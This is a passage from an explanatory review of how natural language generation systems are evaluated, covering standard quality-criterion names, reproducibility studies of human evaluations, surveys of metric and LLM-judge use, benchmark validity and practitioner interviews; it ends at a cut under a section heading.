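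The low agreement also makes the figure of 71 much less reliable than it looks. It depends on one team's decisions about which differences matter, and another team using the same guidelines would probably have sorted many evaluations differently. Neither test covered the final version of the instructions, so there is no alpha for the annotations behind the published results. Some of the same researchers were therefore too confident when they later claimed that two thirds of the 204 names reflect no real difference in what was assessed. The counts of names and missing definitions are more reliable because they require far less judgement.

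Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, independently support the broader finding. They surveyed 105 chatbot papers from six conferences, and only five of the papers came from the conference that Howcroft and colleagues studied. They concluded that nearly half the evaluations of "fluency" assessed grammaticality or naturalness, and that half of those of "coherence" assessed relevance, consistency or keeping to the context. Their scheme divides criteria quite differently from that of Howcroft and colleagues. It sorts more than 27 criteria into seven groups, one of which, writing quality, includes fluency, grammaticality, correctness, readability and understandability. Both surveys found that papers conflate criteria, but the number of distinct criteria depends on how finely one divides them.

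### Sorting criteria by three properties

Belz and colleagues' companion paper offers a way to compare evaluations without relying on names. It classifies each criterion by three properties.

The first property is the type of quality, which can be correctness, goodness or a feature. Correctness criteria have a general definition of a perfect output, such as a text with no grammatical errors. Goodness criteria have no such maximum, since a text without any awkward phrases might still be more fluent. For a feature, neither end of the scale is better in general, as with humour, which suits a story but not a nursing report.

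The second property is the aspect of the output being evaluated, which may be its form, its content or both. The third is the frame of reference, or what the evaluator has to consult. This may be the output alone, the system's input, or something outside the system, such as a database or a reader carrying out a task. Each of the three properties has three options, which gives 27 groups. In the meeting notices, spelling belongs to correctness of form, judged from the output alone. Naming the right day belongs to correctness of content, judged relative to the email.

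Belz and colleagues separate these properties from how an evaluation is run. To turn a criterion into a measure, researchers decide whether the assessment is objective or subjective, whether it scores outputs singly or against each other, and whether it looks at the text or at its effects. They complete the method by specifying twelve details of experimental design, such as the number of evaluators and the instructions they receive. Under this scheme, timing people as they read a text and asking them how easy it was to read are different ways of assessing the same group of qualities, although the two evaluations look unrelated.

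The scheme helps to explain what it means to repeat an evaluation. Repetitions range from the strictest, which keeps all 18 properties the same, to the loosest, which keeps only the criterion and might replace ratings with reading times. However, the 27 groups are too coarse to identify every criterion. Fluency and readability can both fall under the goodness of a whole text judged on its own, and the 2020 paper leaves open how to divide the groups further.

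### A taxonomy of standard names

In *QCET*, Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024) introduced the next attempt, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy, as an interactive tool. They reported that researchers still used widely differing names and definitions, and conceded that the earlier list of 71 criteria was "unwieldy" and hard to learn.

*Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) presents a larger version of the taxonomy, with 114 criteria. It is based on 933 evaluations, the original 478 plus 455 from 120 recent papers across language processing. An extended account, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), gives 111 criteria and explains how the list grew. The researchers first filled logical gaps in the 71 criteria, keeping a new one only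 if they could find an example in the literature, which brought the total to 92. The recent papers then added 19, nearly all from evaluations with automatic metrics. Belz and colleagues take the small number of additions as validation of the taxonomy. It does suggest good coverage, but the same team built the categories and fitted the papers into them. A harder test would be whether outsiders choose the same category for the same evaluation.

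The taxonomy branches by frame of reference, then by type of quality, then by aspect of output, and each criterion has a code that records its path through these branches. Belz and colleagues trace through it an evaluation by Novikova and colleagues, who had people rate the "naturalness" of short texts. The Novikova paper doesn't define naturalness, but it reports that raters were asked, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?"

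This question can be answered from the output alone, so the path starts at quality of outputs in their own right. The type is goodness, because more resemblance to a native speaker is always better and the question is not about countable errors. The question concerns the output as a whole, not its form or content in particular. That branch includes humanlikeness and, beneath it, the more specific criterion of native speaker likeness (QOG-w-4.1). A keyword search for "naturalness" would have led to a different branch, for texts that suit their situation. As Belz and colleagues point out, "Is your bank account overdrawn" is good English but an odd thing to say in the middle of a recipe.

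When the name, the definition and the question conflict, the rule is to follow the question, because it is what the raters answered. But for most evaluations in the 20-year survey, the researchers had not published the question. Even when the wording is quoted in full, it can be unclear which qualities it covers. One team told its raters that a fluent question "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic". Belz and colleagues counted three qualities in this definition in 2020 but two in 2025.

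The taxonomy's definitions are also thin. It defines fluency by saying that a better system produces more fluent outputs. The researchers chose this circular wording to avoid defining one criterion in terms of another. The accompanying notes are more useful, explaining, for instance, that very short sentences with a repetitive structure would score well on readability but not on fluency. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, a standard name can point evaluators to the same background concept, but each team still has to systematise it.

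Some entries, such as "low perplexity" and similarity to target outputs (which BLEU measures), do not clearly separate the criterion from the metric. Few teams want low perplexity for its own sake, but Belz and colleagues wanted to describe what evaluations assess rather than prescribe what they should assess, and the entries do that accurately.

### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

A standard name is of little use if the paper doesn't describe the rest of the experiment. Shimorina and Belz therefore designed a form for recording the details, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), with questions that drew on both 2020 papers. A second version followed in 2022, and *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the third.

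The form has five sections: the paper and its resources, the system, the sample of outputs and the evaluators, the criteria, and ethics. Researchers fill in the criteria section once for each criterion. They enter the name and definition that the evaluators saw, then the matching standard name from QCET, so that readers can see any mismatch. Version 3.0 also splits up questions that covered too much. It replaces one question about the kind of evaluators with four, on whether they were experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any of them were the researchers.

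Ideally, a team completes the form and registers it publicly before the experiment, so that the team cannot quietly change the criterion after seeing the results. Belz and Thomson admit that such a long form takes time and effort to fill in, especially the first time, but they believe the gain in rigour is worth it.

### What happened when researchers repeated evaluations

The datasheet has been used mainly in ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat one another's human evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, report that only 13% of the papers the project considered were practical to reproduce and had enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments they selected turned out to have flaws that made it doubtful whether they were worth repeating. The team had to standardise the experiments before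 reproducing each one twice.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* reports eight reproductions of six experiments. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) measure variation with CV*, which expresses the spread of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. They call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to 30 medium and higher values poor. They also check whether each pair of systems keeps the same order in the reproduction.

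| What people judged | Evaluators per study | Form of answer | Mean CV* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | Best, worst or neither | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Preservation of meaning in paraphrases | 120 in each repeat | Better of two | 4.11 | 6 of 6, twice |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 1 to 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Preservation of meaning in restyled sentences | 6 | 0 to 100 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
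| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | Ranking of two | 33.89 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual truth of scientific definitions | 2 | Error or no error | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

The CV* values for the two experiments with two repeats are not strictly comparable with the others.

The repeat of the readability experiment ranked the systems in the same order but gave them lower scores. The means for the two systems fell from 4.08 and 4.71 to 3.14 and 3.85, and the mean for the reference questions and answers fell from 4.95 to 4.38. A publisher who required a score of 4 would have accepted both systems after the original experiment and neither after the repeat. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had people rank explanations of fact-checks by how well they covered the important points. Their results differed slightly from the original ones but supported the same conclusions.

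The worst result was for factual truth, seemingly the most objective of the six criteria. Two evaluators, who could use the internet, looked for errors in definitions of scientific terms. In the original study, both evaluators found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems, which ranked the systems clearly. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. An unclear criterion name probably does not explain the difference, because the question "Does this definition contain an error?" is plain. Checking specialist facts is hard, and with only two evaluators, the results depend heavily on who they are. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note that identical experiments can give different results because of the sample of evaluators or items, as well as poor practice.

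Belz and colleagues also used language models as evaluators for the three experiments with conflicting results. The models ranked the systems for factual truth in the same order as the original evaluators had. The organisers think the evaluations that agree are more likely to be correct, though several models can make the same mistake.

Across 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, evaluations with more evaluators and fewer possible answers tended to reproduce better. Of the 14 experiments with at least seven evaluators, 13 had a CV* below 23 (lower values mean closer reproduction). Comparing outputs gave a somewhat lower average CV* than scoring them one at a time (16.35 against 23.06), and the two worst results came from asking people to count things, such as redundancies. The set of experiments was small and varied, so these associations do not establish which design choice made the difference.

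Two experiments that assessed the informativeness of outputs relative to the input differed widely in reproducibility, although the classification puts them in the same group. One had seven people pick the best and worst output, and its CV* was 1.08. The other had four people score outputs from 1 to 5, and its CV* was 52.07 with one repeat. Researchers can use standard names to identify which results ought to agree, but the results also depend on the procedure. The reproductions also don't show that the datasheet itself makes evaluations more reliable, because there was no comparison with laboratories that worked without it.

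### Can names be standard if needs differ?

Researchers who want standard names for quality criteria argue that a field cannot build on its results if nobody knows which results concern the same quality. For example, an experiment on whether BLEU correlates with fluency means little if the human scores for "fluency" measured three different qualities. Regulators may soon face the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of some powerful models, and Belz, Mille and Thomson suggest that a regulator could use QCET to check whether a developer had assessed what the rules require.

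The objection to standard criteria is that a text can be good in one setting and bad in another, so evaluators should choose criteria to suit the job. FEMTI rested on this idea, and *How to do human evaluation*, a guide to user studies, also helps researchers select methods that suit their task. Belz and colleagues had some sympathy with the objection in 2020, and did not propose standard names because researchers were so used to designing evaluations for each occasion that doing so seemed "unrealistic for now".

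Treating the choice of a criterion as separate from its naming resolves much of the conflict. QCET does not require anyone to evaluate humour, for example. The extended account describes a company that wants software to pick out the highlights of a hotel description. Leaving out half the source would be a serious fault in a translation, but it is the purpose here. The company would therefore ignore the standard criterion "absence of omissions" and use "absence of additions", because the output must not mention a swimming pool that isn't in the description. The company chooses criteria to suit its context, and using the standard names lets other people know which ones it chose.

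The objection has more force when the context changes what a criterion means. The 20-year survey defines "usefulness for task/information need" as the degree to which an output is useful for a given task, such as a description that helps someone choose an area to buy a house in. A discharge summary that tells a patient which tablets to stop would fit the same definition, but the two scores should not be compared. Belz, Mille and Thomson expect evaluations of the same criterion to agree only when they cover the same systems, task and data, so comparison requires much more than a shared name.

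Standardising existing practice also carries a risk, because researchers may not have been measuring the right things. Howcroft and colleagues thought a proper standard should draw on research in other fields, such as the long history of work on readability, and Liang and Li consulted dictionaries and papers in linguistics and education. Belz and colleagues reply that a prescriptive list is very hard to justify objectively. Their standard instead describes existing practice, which makes it easier to map old evaluations onto it.

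### Are researchers using the standards?

Howcroft and colleagues' paper has 172 citations in the Scopus database, and Yang and colleagues used QCET to classify criteria in thousands of papers. This is good evidence that researchers have noticed the work, but it doesn't show that they follow the survey's advice or use standard names when they design their own evaluations.

Evidence that new evaluations use the datasheet is much weaker. Participants in the reproduction studies filled it in because the organisers encouraged them to. No laboratory from outside the project took part in the 2025 edition, which was probably the last. Belz and Thomson wrote that year that sharing the complete details of a human evaluation was still "practically unheard of". Conferences have introduced their own checklists, but the organisers of the reproduction studies find that papers still lack the information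 needed to repeat the work. Rival formats for standardised reporting also keep appearing, such as *EvalCards* (2025).

Researchers seldom mention the problem themselves. *What Limits Us?* (2026), which analyzes the limitations that language-processing researchers acknowledge in their papers, found that 1.13% reported a gap in reproducibility, a category that includes insufficient documentation. The 20-year survey found missing information far more often, although the two studies cover different papers and count different things.

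Reiter (2024), in *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, blames the flaws on a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful experiments and reports. He suggests that journals start by changing how they review papers. Reviewers could begin by asking for the exact question that the raters answered, which takes almost no effort to provide.

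## Surveys of which metrics published papers use

Readers may know how BLEU works without knowing which quality a research team wanted to measure with it. Two surveys looked for this information in recent papers. In the first, nine researchers read 110 papers. The second used language models to analyze more than 14,000 papers, and people checked samples of the results.

### Six metrics per paper

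*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) surveys all 36 main-track papers from the 2023 International Natural Language Generation Conference and 74 from the generation track of that year's annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Eight of the 110 papers did not evaluate a text generation system. In the other 102, the researchers recorded 634 uses of automatic metrics, about six per paper, under 283 names.

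They merged these names into 38 families of similar metrics. BLEU and its variants had 95 uses and ROUGE had 92. The next family, with 55, measured how varied the word sequences in the output were. BERTScore had 40.

The researchers who used these metrics rarely explained why they had chosen them.

| Reason given for using the metric | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 486 | 76.9% |
| Earlier work used it | 65 | 10.3% |
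| It correlates with human judgement | 5 | 0.8% |
| Another reason, such as measuring fluency or diversity | 76 | 12.0% |

Following earlier work can be a good reason to choose a metric. A team that wants to compare its translation system with one from 2019 may have only a BLEU score for the older system. But two BLEU scores are comparable only if both teams calculated them the same way. If one team's software treats "Friday." as a single word and the other's separates the full stop, the same output can get different scores. Schmidtová and colleagues found no implementation details in 63.6% of the papers that used BLEU.

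The 76.9% figure is based on what researchers wrote, and they may have had reasons they left out. Conference papers have page limits, and translation specialists rarely need an explanation for the use of BLEU. The figure also depends on what the annotators recognised as a reason. They recorded reasons as free text and did not measure their agreement on them. Six annotators who read the same four papers agreed only moderately on most of the features that were tested for agreement.

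Gehrmann and colleagues earlier found that researchers explained their choice of metrics in 30.3% of 66 papers from 2021. They counted papers, while the later survey counted uses of metrics, so comparing the two results doesn't show that the practice has declined since then. For example, a paper that explained only one of its six metrics would count towards the 30.3% but would add five unexplained uses to the later survey.

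Researchers may use an average of six metrics because they trust none of them alone and so report as many as possible, a "kitchen-sink" approach, or because they pick each metric to cover a different quality. There is some evidence of deliberate variety. Gehrmann and colleagues found that 57.1% of the 2021 papers to which the question applied used metrics from at least two categories, usually one for similarity to a reference and one for diversity.

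Researchers could learn more about their metrics by comparing the scores with human ratings of the same outputs. People evaluated outputs in 59 of the papers from 2023, but most of the research teams did not check whether the metrics agreed with the human ratings. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that some teams may have wanted the two kinds of evaluation to measure different things. If so, the results did not have to agree, but readers would need to know which quality each was meant to measure.

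### Reading 14,171 papers with language models

One year of papers cannot show a trend, so Yang and colleagues collected all 14,171 main-conference papers published from 2020 to 2025 at four language-processing conferences, including the two in the earlier survey. Three openly available models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B) answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper: whether it dealt with text generation, and whether it used automatic metrics, LLM judges or human evaluation. For each "yes", the model quoted its evidence and listed details such as the names of metrics and criteria.

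The researchers took the majority answer and pooled the lists. A fourth model then checked the results against the full text and corrected them. Running the models cost about $50 in total.

Yang and colleagues kept the 30 most common tasks that produce open-ended text. They excluded classification and tasks such as writing code, where running the program shows whether it works. This left 3,334 papers, of which 78.1% dealt with dialogue, translation, summarisation or question answering.

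To check the models, pairs of researchers independently annotated 110 papers, and a third person settled any disagreements.

| Question | The two people agreed | The models' final answer matched the people's |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper deal with text generation? | 82% | 77% |
| Does it use automatic metrics? | 80% | 75% |
| Does it use LLM judges? | 89% | 95% |
| Does it use human evaluation? | 92% | 90% |

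The models produced few false negatives but too many false positives. Annotators rejected a quarter of the papers that the models had labelled as containing human evaluation of generated text. Most of these errors involved papers that the annotators did not consider text generation, and later filtering removed many of these papers. Among papers that both the annotators and the models classified as text generation, their labels for human evaluation matched 96.2% of the time. The figures for the 3,334 papers are therefore probably accurate to within a few percentage points.

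The data on criteria are weaker. The models sorted 7,418 different names for criteria into an extended version of QCET, the taxonomy of standard names. Two annotators rated a sample of 155 of these decisions, with average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. However, the models were given only the name of each criterion, without its definition or the question that raters answered. The data therefore record what researchers called their criteria, and Howcroft and colleagues had found that these names often differ from what the researchers assessed.

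### Common metrics and distinctive ones

A metric can be common in translation papers because it suits translation or because researchers use it everywhere. Yang and colleagues separate these possibilities with a likelihood ratio, which epidemiologists call relative risk. For two terms A and B, such as a task and a metric, it compares how often B appears in papers with A and in papers without A:

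LR(A → B) = P(B | A) / P(B | not A)

BLEU appears in 81.5% of translation papers, and its ratio for translation is 2.63. Dividing the first number by the second gives its frequency in all the other papers, about 31%:

LR(translation → BLEU) = 0.815 / 0.310 = 2.63

BLEU is very common in translation papers but only mildly distinctive of them. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, is less common than BLEU in translation papers but very rare elsewhere, so it has a ratio of 19.

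The ratio can be misleading when few papers are involved. Question-answering papers were 9.4 times as likely as others (136 of 462 papers against 90 of 2,872) to report exact match, which gives credit only when an output is identical to the reference. Papers that reported a metric called coverage were 9.2 times as likely as others to have people judge one particular kind of factual accuracy, but only three papers did both. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested each pair for significance, correcting for the large number of pairs. Of these two links, only the one between question answering and exact match was significant.

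### Why BLEU and ROUGE persist

Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, recalls that none of the 25 papers at the 1990 conference on language generation included a structured quantitative test. By 2010, BLEU had become the standard metric for translation and ROUGE for summarisation. Both also remain common outside language-processing conferences. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a review of 113 articles, found ROUGE in 74 of them and BLEU in 60.

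Yang and colleagues call this persistence "metric inertia". The term fits question answering better than translation. In translation, BLEU's share fell from 88.6% of papers in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when COMET had reached 39.0%. In question answering, 27.1% of papers in 2025 still used exact match, which would mark "on Friday" wrong if the reference answer was "Friday".

Papers use metrics based on shared wording partly for practical reasons. Many older datasets supply only one reference for each input, and these metrics are a fast, repeatable way to use it. Yang and colleagues advise translation researchers to keep BLEU for comparison with earlier work and to rely on newer metrics for evidence of quality.

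As text generation improves, comparing a system's output with a reference text becomes harder to justify. Reiter points out that similarity to a human text is a poor measure of success if we expect the system to write better than people do. Suppose a busy doctor writes a muddled discharge summary and a language model produces a clear one from the same notes. If the doctor's version is the reference, improving the wording can lower the model's score.

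### Do researchers match metrics to criteria?

Yang and colleagues also used the likelihood ratio to look for links between the metrics that papers reported and the criteria that people or LLM judges assessed in the same papers. For example, among dialogue papers with human evaluation, those that reported BLEU were 2.02 times as likely as the rest to have people rate fluency.

Nearly all the significant links were between a common metric and a common criterion. In dialogue and summarisation, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR (another reference-based metric) all tended to appear with coherence, fluency and relevance. One exception was FactCC, a metric designed to detect factual errors in summaries, which mostly appeared with factual truth. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers choose metrics and criteria largely independently, using whatever is popular for each.

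The data do not fully support this conclusion, because two terms can appear in the same paper for opposite reasons. One team may report BLEU in the belief that it measures fluency. Another may report it for comparison with older systems and ask people about fluency because BLEU does not measure it. Only the first team has conflated a metric with a criterion, but both papers strengthen the link between BLEU and fluency in the data.

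In a smaller manual check, two annotators read the passages that introduced 183 metrics in 50 papers, looking for any statement of what each metric measured. One annotator found such a statement for 28% of the metrics and the other for 36%; both found one for 21%. Their judgements matched for 77.6% of the metrics, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. In 6% of the papers, both annotators found a statement for every metric.

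Researchers explained the most widely used metrics least often. They named a criterion for 12% of mentions of BLEU, 11% of mentions of ROUGE and none of the mentions of BERTScore or METEOR. The metrics they did explain were mostly specialised, such as Distinct, which measures diversity by counting different n-grams.

The few researchers who stated a criterion for BLEU disagreed on whether it measured coherence, retention of content, or relevance. For perplexity, they named fluency, coherence and style. Readers therefore cannot rely on convention to infer a criterion that a paper doesn't state. The sample is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but even by the more generous annotator's count, nearly two thirds of the metrics had no stated criterion.

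### The rise of LLM judges

Fewer than 1% of the papers used LLM judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. The use of LLM judges clearly grew rapidly, but the three-point gap in 2025 is too small, given the errors in the extraction, to establish which method was more common that year. The models also sometimes counted learned metrics as LLM judges.

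LLM judges and human evaluators often assess different qualities. Fluency was the most common criterion in human evaluations, but it was not among the ten most common for LLM judges, which most often assessed correctness. In dialogue papers, researchers often used LLM judges to assess helpfulness and the absence of toxic content. Perhaps researchers saw less need to check fluency. Reiter observes that text from large language models is almost always fluent and readable, so evaluators now put more emphasis on accuracy, omissions and suitability for the context.

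### How many teams check their judges?

Yang and colleagues found 254 papers in which researchers had explicitly compared a judge's verdicts with those of people. Whether this is a large or small proportion depends on which papers are counted in the total.

| Group of papers | Number | Share that compared judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| All papers analysed | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers that used LLM judges | 679 | 37.4% |
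| Papers that used both LLM judges and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

The study's abstract gives the first figure, "fewer than 8% of papers", but four fifths of the papers surveyed had no judge to check. The second figure is the best measure of how often researchers check the judges they use. In 2025 alone, 16% of all papers, or about a third of those with judges, included such a check.

In 179 papers, researchers used both judges and human evaluators but did not compare their verdicts. In 76.3% of these papers, both had assessed at least one of the same criteria, so a comparison would usually have required little extra work.

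The other 246 papers that used judges had no human evaluation. Some teams may have relied on published evidence about the same judge. Yang and colleagues accept this in their checklist, as long as a public dataset of human judgements covers the criterion. However, evidence that a judge can assess helpfulness in English conversations would not show that it can spot a missing drug in a discharge summary.

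Medical researchers also check their LLM judges unevenly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested the judge for any kind of bias, such as a preference for the first of two answers.

### Agreement between judges and people, by criterion

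Yang and colleagues first tried using a language model to collect the agreement scores. It found an average of 4.31 results per paper, whereas human annotators found 13.86. The software that converted the papers to plain text had lost most of the tables, where researchers usually report results for separate criteria. The remaining text was often about overall quality, which accounted for 26.3% of the model's results but only 5.9% of the annotators'. The researchers therefore used the annotators' results from 70 papers and kept the criteria with more than ten results each.

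Judges matched people best on overall quality, with a moderately high median correlation. The medians for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4, and the results varied widely. Judges also matched people poorly on whether a text was useful for its task, so a good correlation for overall quality is weak evidence that the same judge can score fluency or usefulness. The comparison is rough because it combines results from different papers, judges and datasets. All the papers date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

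A low correlation can have causes other than a poor judge. If nearly all the texts are fluent, most will get a 4 or 5 out of 5, and small disagreements between raters can hide real differences between the texts. Unreliable human ratings also limit how high the correlation can be.

The medical studies illustrate this limit. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 between judges and experts on structured documentation, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. In one reasoning evaluation, a panel of LLM judges agreed with clinicians at 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43, so it is unreasonable to attribute most of the disagreement to the judges.

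High agreement can also mislead if it is only between models. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may miss errors made by a system from the same family because both have the same gaps in their knowledge. In 27 of the 49 studies, all the judges were GPT models. Comparing such a judge with another GPT model would not expose a shared gap, but an expert who knew the right answer could.

### Have judges replaced human evaluation?

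Papers that use LLM judges include human evaluation more often than other papers do. People evaluated outputs in 433 of the 679 papers with judges (64%) and in 1,278 of the other 2,655 (48%). This suggests that researchers replacing people with judges is not the only reason human evaluation has become less common as LLM judges have become more common.

That difference could arise because judges are more common in certain tasks or years. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The results below are ratios, so 1 means no difference. The last column gives the uncertainty range.

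| Factor | Likelihood of human evaluation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paper uses LLM judges | 1.28 | 1.16 to 1.41 |
| Published in 2025 rather than 2020 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| Machine translation | 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Question answering | 0.51 | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Summarisation | 1.15 | 1.02 to 1.30 |
| Dialogue | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.31 |

Papers with judges were still 28% more likely than comparable papers to include human evaluation. The type of task mattered more. Question-answering papers were about half as likely as others to include it, and their number has grown quickly, which would lower the overall share even if evaluation practices stayed the same. After these adjustments, the regression still leaves a decline of about 14% in 2025 unexplained.

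These results are evidence against judges simply replacing human evaluation, but they do not rule out replacement in some papers. Teams that take evaluation seriously may use every available method, which would make judges and human evaluation tend to appear in the same papers even if other teams had stopped paying raters. The regression also cannot show what any team would have done without a judge.

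The role of human evaluation may also have changed. In 254 of the 433 papers that used both human evaluation and a model as judge, the researchers compared the two, so at least part of the human evaluation served to check the judge. A team that would once have paid people to rate 1,000 outputs might now ask them to rate 100 and use a model for the rest. The survey would count either study as a paper with human evaluation.

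### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Many developers of language models report scores on published benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of test items with a scoring method. Developers therefore choose a metric by choosing a benchmark, and they often name the benchmark instead of stating a quality criterion. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

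Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmarks directly by running 53 models on 56 of them. They excluded eight that did not separate the models well or had formatting problems. They then grouped benchmarks said to measure the same concept and compared how they ranked the models. If the benchmarks' names are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should produce similar rankings, and those rankings should be less similar to a knowledge benchmark's.

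Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of poor design, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently. Rankings for reasoning and knowledge were about as similar across the two concepts as within each. This could mean that the benchmarks measure the same thing, but the analysis did not adjust for the models' general ability, which could also make the rankings similar, just as age makes children's height and vocabulary increase together.

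The scoring method also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, using the same answer format predicted similar rankings more strongly than measuring the same concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between LLM judges and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept disappeared. If one judge scores a model's texts highly on two criteria, the scores may therefore be similar partly because the same judge gave both.

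BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, can also reflect how well a model reasons. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about missing information. In the tests, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that companies often report no other bias result when they release a model.

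## The 2022 interviews and survey of NLG practitioners

Zhou and colleagues asked practitioners why they made their evaluation choices, which published papers seldom explain. The study came out in May 2022, before LLM judges were in common use and about six months before ChatGPT was released.

### The interviews and the questionnaire

Zhou and colleagues began with 18 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. They then surveyed a broader group of 61 practitioners. Starting with interviews was sensible because a questionnaire only collects answers to questions its designers thought of. For example, the interviewees used "human evaluation" for several different procedures. A single survey question about trust in human evaluation would have mixed these together, so respondents separately rated their own inspection of outputs,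 crowd workers' scores, and data on how people use a product.

The researchers took their framework from measurement modelling, so they asked what people wanted from a system separately from how they measured it. If an interviewer starts by asking the developer of the meeting notices how they evaluate their system, the developer will probably name a metric, and the interviewer may never learn what it is supposed to measure. If the interviewer first asks what makes a notice good, the developer has to name qualities, such as giving the right day. The interviewer can then find out whether any of the developer's metrics measures them.

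### Treating fluency and grammaticality as one criterion

Some practitioners conflated criteria, for example by treating fluency and grammaticality as the same quality. A text can easily have one without the other. "Staff are hereby given notice that the meeting is one which has been moved to Friday" is grammatical, but few people would call it fluent. "Meeting moved to Friday, see you there" reads smoothly, although it lacks an article and an auxiliary verb. An evaluator who counts grammatical errors would rate the first notice higher, even though it is clumsier.

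This conflation probably did less harm when systems often produced broken sentences, since a text that failed on grammar usually failed on fluency too. Recent models make so few grammatical errors that nearly every text gets full marks for grammar, and the score no longer helps distinguish smooth writing from stiff writing.

The interviews also help explain why Howcroft and colleagues found that many published evaluations of "fluency" had assessed grammaticality. Careless reporting could have caused that mismatch, but the interviews suggest that some practitioners do not distinguish the two qualities when they talk about their work either.

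### Answering a question about quality with a metric

Practitioners also conflated criteria with metrics. In the clearest example, an interviewee who was asked about performance criteria cited the best published perplexity and didn't name any quality that the text should have.

The interviewee may have understood "criteria" to mean pass marks. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a later interview study, cites the perplexity answer as a case of conflation. Yet it defines criteria as performance standards, such as an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) above 0.95. Matching the best published perplexity is a valid criterion by that definition. Eighteen interviews can show that practitioners sometimes talk this way, but not how many do.

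### What a team loses when the metric replaces the criterion

A model's perplexity does not depend on how the software uses the model's probabilities to choose words. Always picking the most probable next word may produce dull, repetitive text, while drawing the next word at random according to those probabilities may produce odd text.

A team that wants fluent notices and uses perplexity as a rough guide to fluency can check the metric by reading some notices. If they are repetitive despite excellent perplexity, the team learns that the metric is a poor guide. A team that has stopped distinguishing fluency from perplexity cannot learn this, because it would not treat anything it read as evidence against the score. It also has no basis for choosing a better metric, because it has no separate idea of fluency against which to judge one.

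The team may also never discuss other criteria. Developers usually inherit perplexity from the field, so a new developer can adopt it without asking whether giving the right day matters more than smooth wording. The staff who receive the notices could answer that question immediately, but they have no opinion on whether a perplexity of 14 is acceptable, so a discussion that starts from the metric leaves them out.

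### Heavy use and limited trust

In the survey, 85% of respondents said they often or always used automatic metrics, but only 50% called these metrics reliable. Respondents expressed more trust in the alternatives.

| Method of evaluation | Respondents who called it reliable |
|---|---|
| Automatic metrics | 50% |
| Ratings by crowd workers | 56% |
| Their own inspection of outputs | 71% |
| Data on how people use the product | 89% |

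In the survey, 85% of respondents said they often use automatic metrics, and 50% called these metrics reliable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35% often use metrics that they do not call reliable. This is the survey's strongest evidence that practitioners rely on measures they only partly trust.

Respondents generally placed more trust in the evaluation methods that are less convenient to use. A computer can calculate BLEU in seconds, whereas usage data require a working product with users, which many academic researchers do not have. Some respondents may therefore have rated usage data as reliable without having worked with any.

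"Reliable" is also ambiguous. Respondents probably meant that they could depend on a method to tell them whether a text was good, not that its results were repeatable, which is what the word means in measurement theory. By that standard, the 89% figure may overstate the reliability of usage data. A log can accurately record that every employee opened a meeting notice, even if the notice gave the wrong day and they opened it because they had to.

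The survey covered 61 people, so the six-point gap between metrics and crowd ratings is too small to interpret. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 39-point gap between metrics and usage data.

### Why practitioners report metrics they only partly trust

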